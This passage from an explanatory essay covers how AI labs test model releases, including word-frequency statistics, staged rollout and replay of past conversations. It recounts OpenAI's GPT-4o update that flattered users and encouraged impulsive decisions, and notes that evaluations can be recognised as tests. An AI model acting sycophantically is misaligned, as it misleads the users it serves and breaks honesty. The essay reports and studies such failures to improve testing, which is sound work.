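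Comparing word frequencies between the old and new models requires a large sample. Suppose a word appears in 4 of 10,000 answers from the old model and 11 of 10,000 from the new one, an increase of 175%. The difference is only 1.8 times its standard error, and in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, many will change that much by chance. With 100,000 answers from each model, the counts might be 40 and 110. The difference would then be 5.7 times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance, even among 50,000 words.

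Both releases have to be given identical prompts, because live traffic changes with the news and the season. Counting phrases as well as single words would catch stock openings. The typical false alarm is an intended change, such as a new formatting style, so someone still has to read the top of the list. OpenAI has compared word use between releases, but comparing the full vocabulary as a routine test before release is a proposal.

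Staged release extends the test to real users while limiting the damage. If a service gives a million answers a day and sends 1% of them to the new model, that model writes 10,000 answers a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. Someone still has to notice it, through the automatic measures or a user's complaint.

User reports cover prompts and habits that testers didn't think of, but they are slow and hard to interpret. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Staff who use the model can provide similar reports earlier. OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

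### How well laboratories' checks have worked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a fault missed before release. It describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a failure of content rather than degenerate output, but the update went through the kind of checks that must also catch loops and padding.

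OpenAI had run automatic evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the positive results and released the update.

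The rollout began on April 24, 2025 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem sooner, because users in the A/B test had approved of the model.

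The approval figures could not reveal this fault, because users often reward flattery. OpenAI thinks its training had the same weakness. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately did not reveal the problem either, because each looked beneficial on its own. Repetitive loops would be easier to catch with user ratings, because hardly anyone likes them, but only if they happened often enough to affect the average.

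According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before release, and a tester's vague unease is hard to act on when nearly everything else looks fine. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it may add a trial phase for volunteers.

Anthropic's checks missed the Claude Code bug in a different way. The faulty change passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and internal use. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions staff tested. In the same period, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing showed no decline. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, found that the instruction lowered the score on one of them by 3%, and removed the instruction. Companies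 write such accounts after a failure, so the accounts don't show how many faults the same checks caught.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a newer method for estimating how often a failure will occur after release. They argue that most evaluations are of little use for this because they cover too few situations, use unrepresentative prompts and are easy to recognise as tests. Instead, they take conversations from an earlier deployment, remove identifying details, cut each one off at a certain point and have the candidate model write the next response. After release, OpenAI can repeat the measurement on real traffic and compare it with the forecast. According to The Decoder, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

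Replay is better at predicting whether a failure will become more or less common than at predicting its rate, and finding rare failures still takes many samples. Replay can also miss loops that develop over several turns, because the earlier turns in each conversation come from the old model. A new model that gradually picks up its own phrases over twenty turns would look normal in a test of one response. To catch this, developers would need to let the candidate write several turns in a row, with another model playing the user. For other failures, they could run the checks for repetition, language, stopping and role markers directly on the replayed answers, using the SFT checkpoint for comparison.
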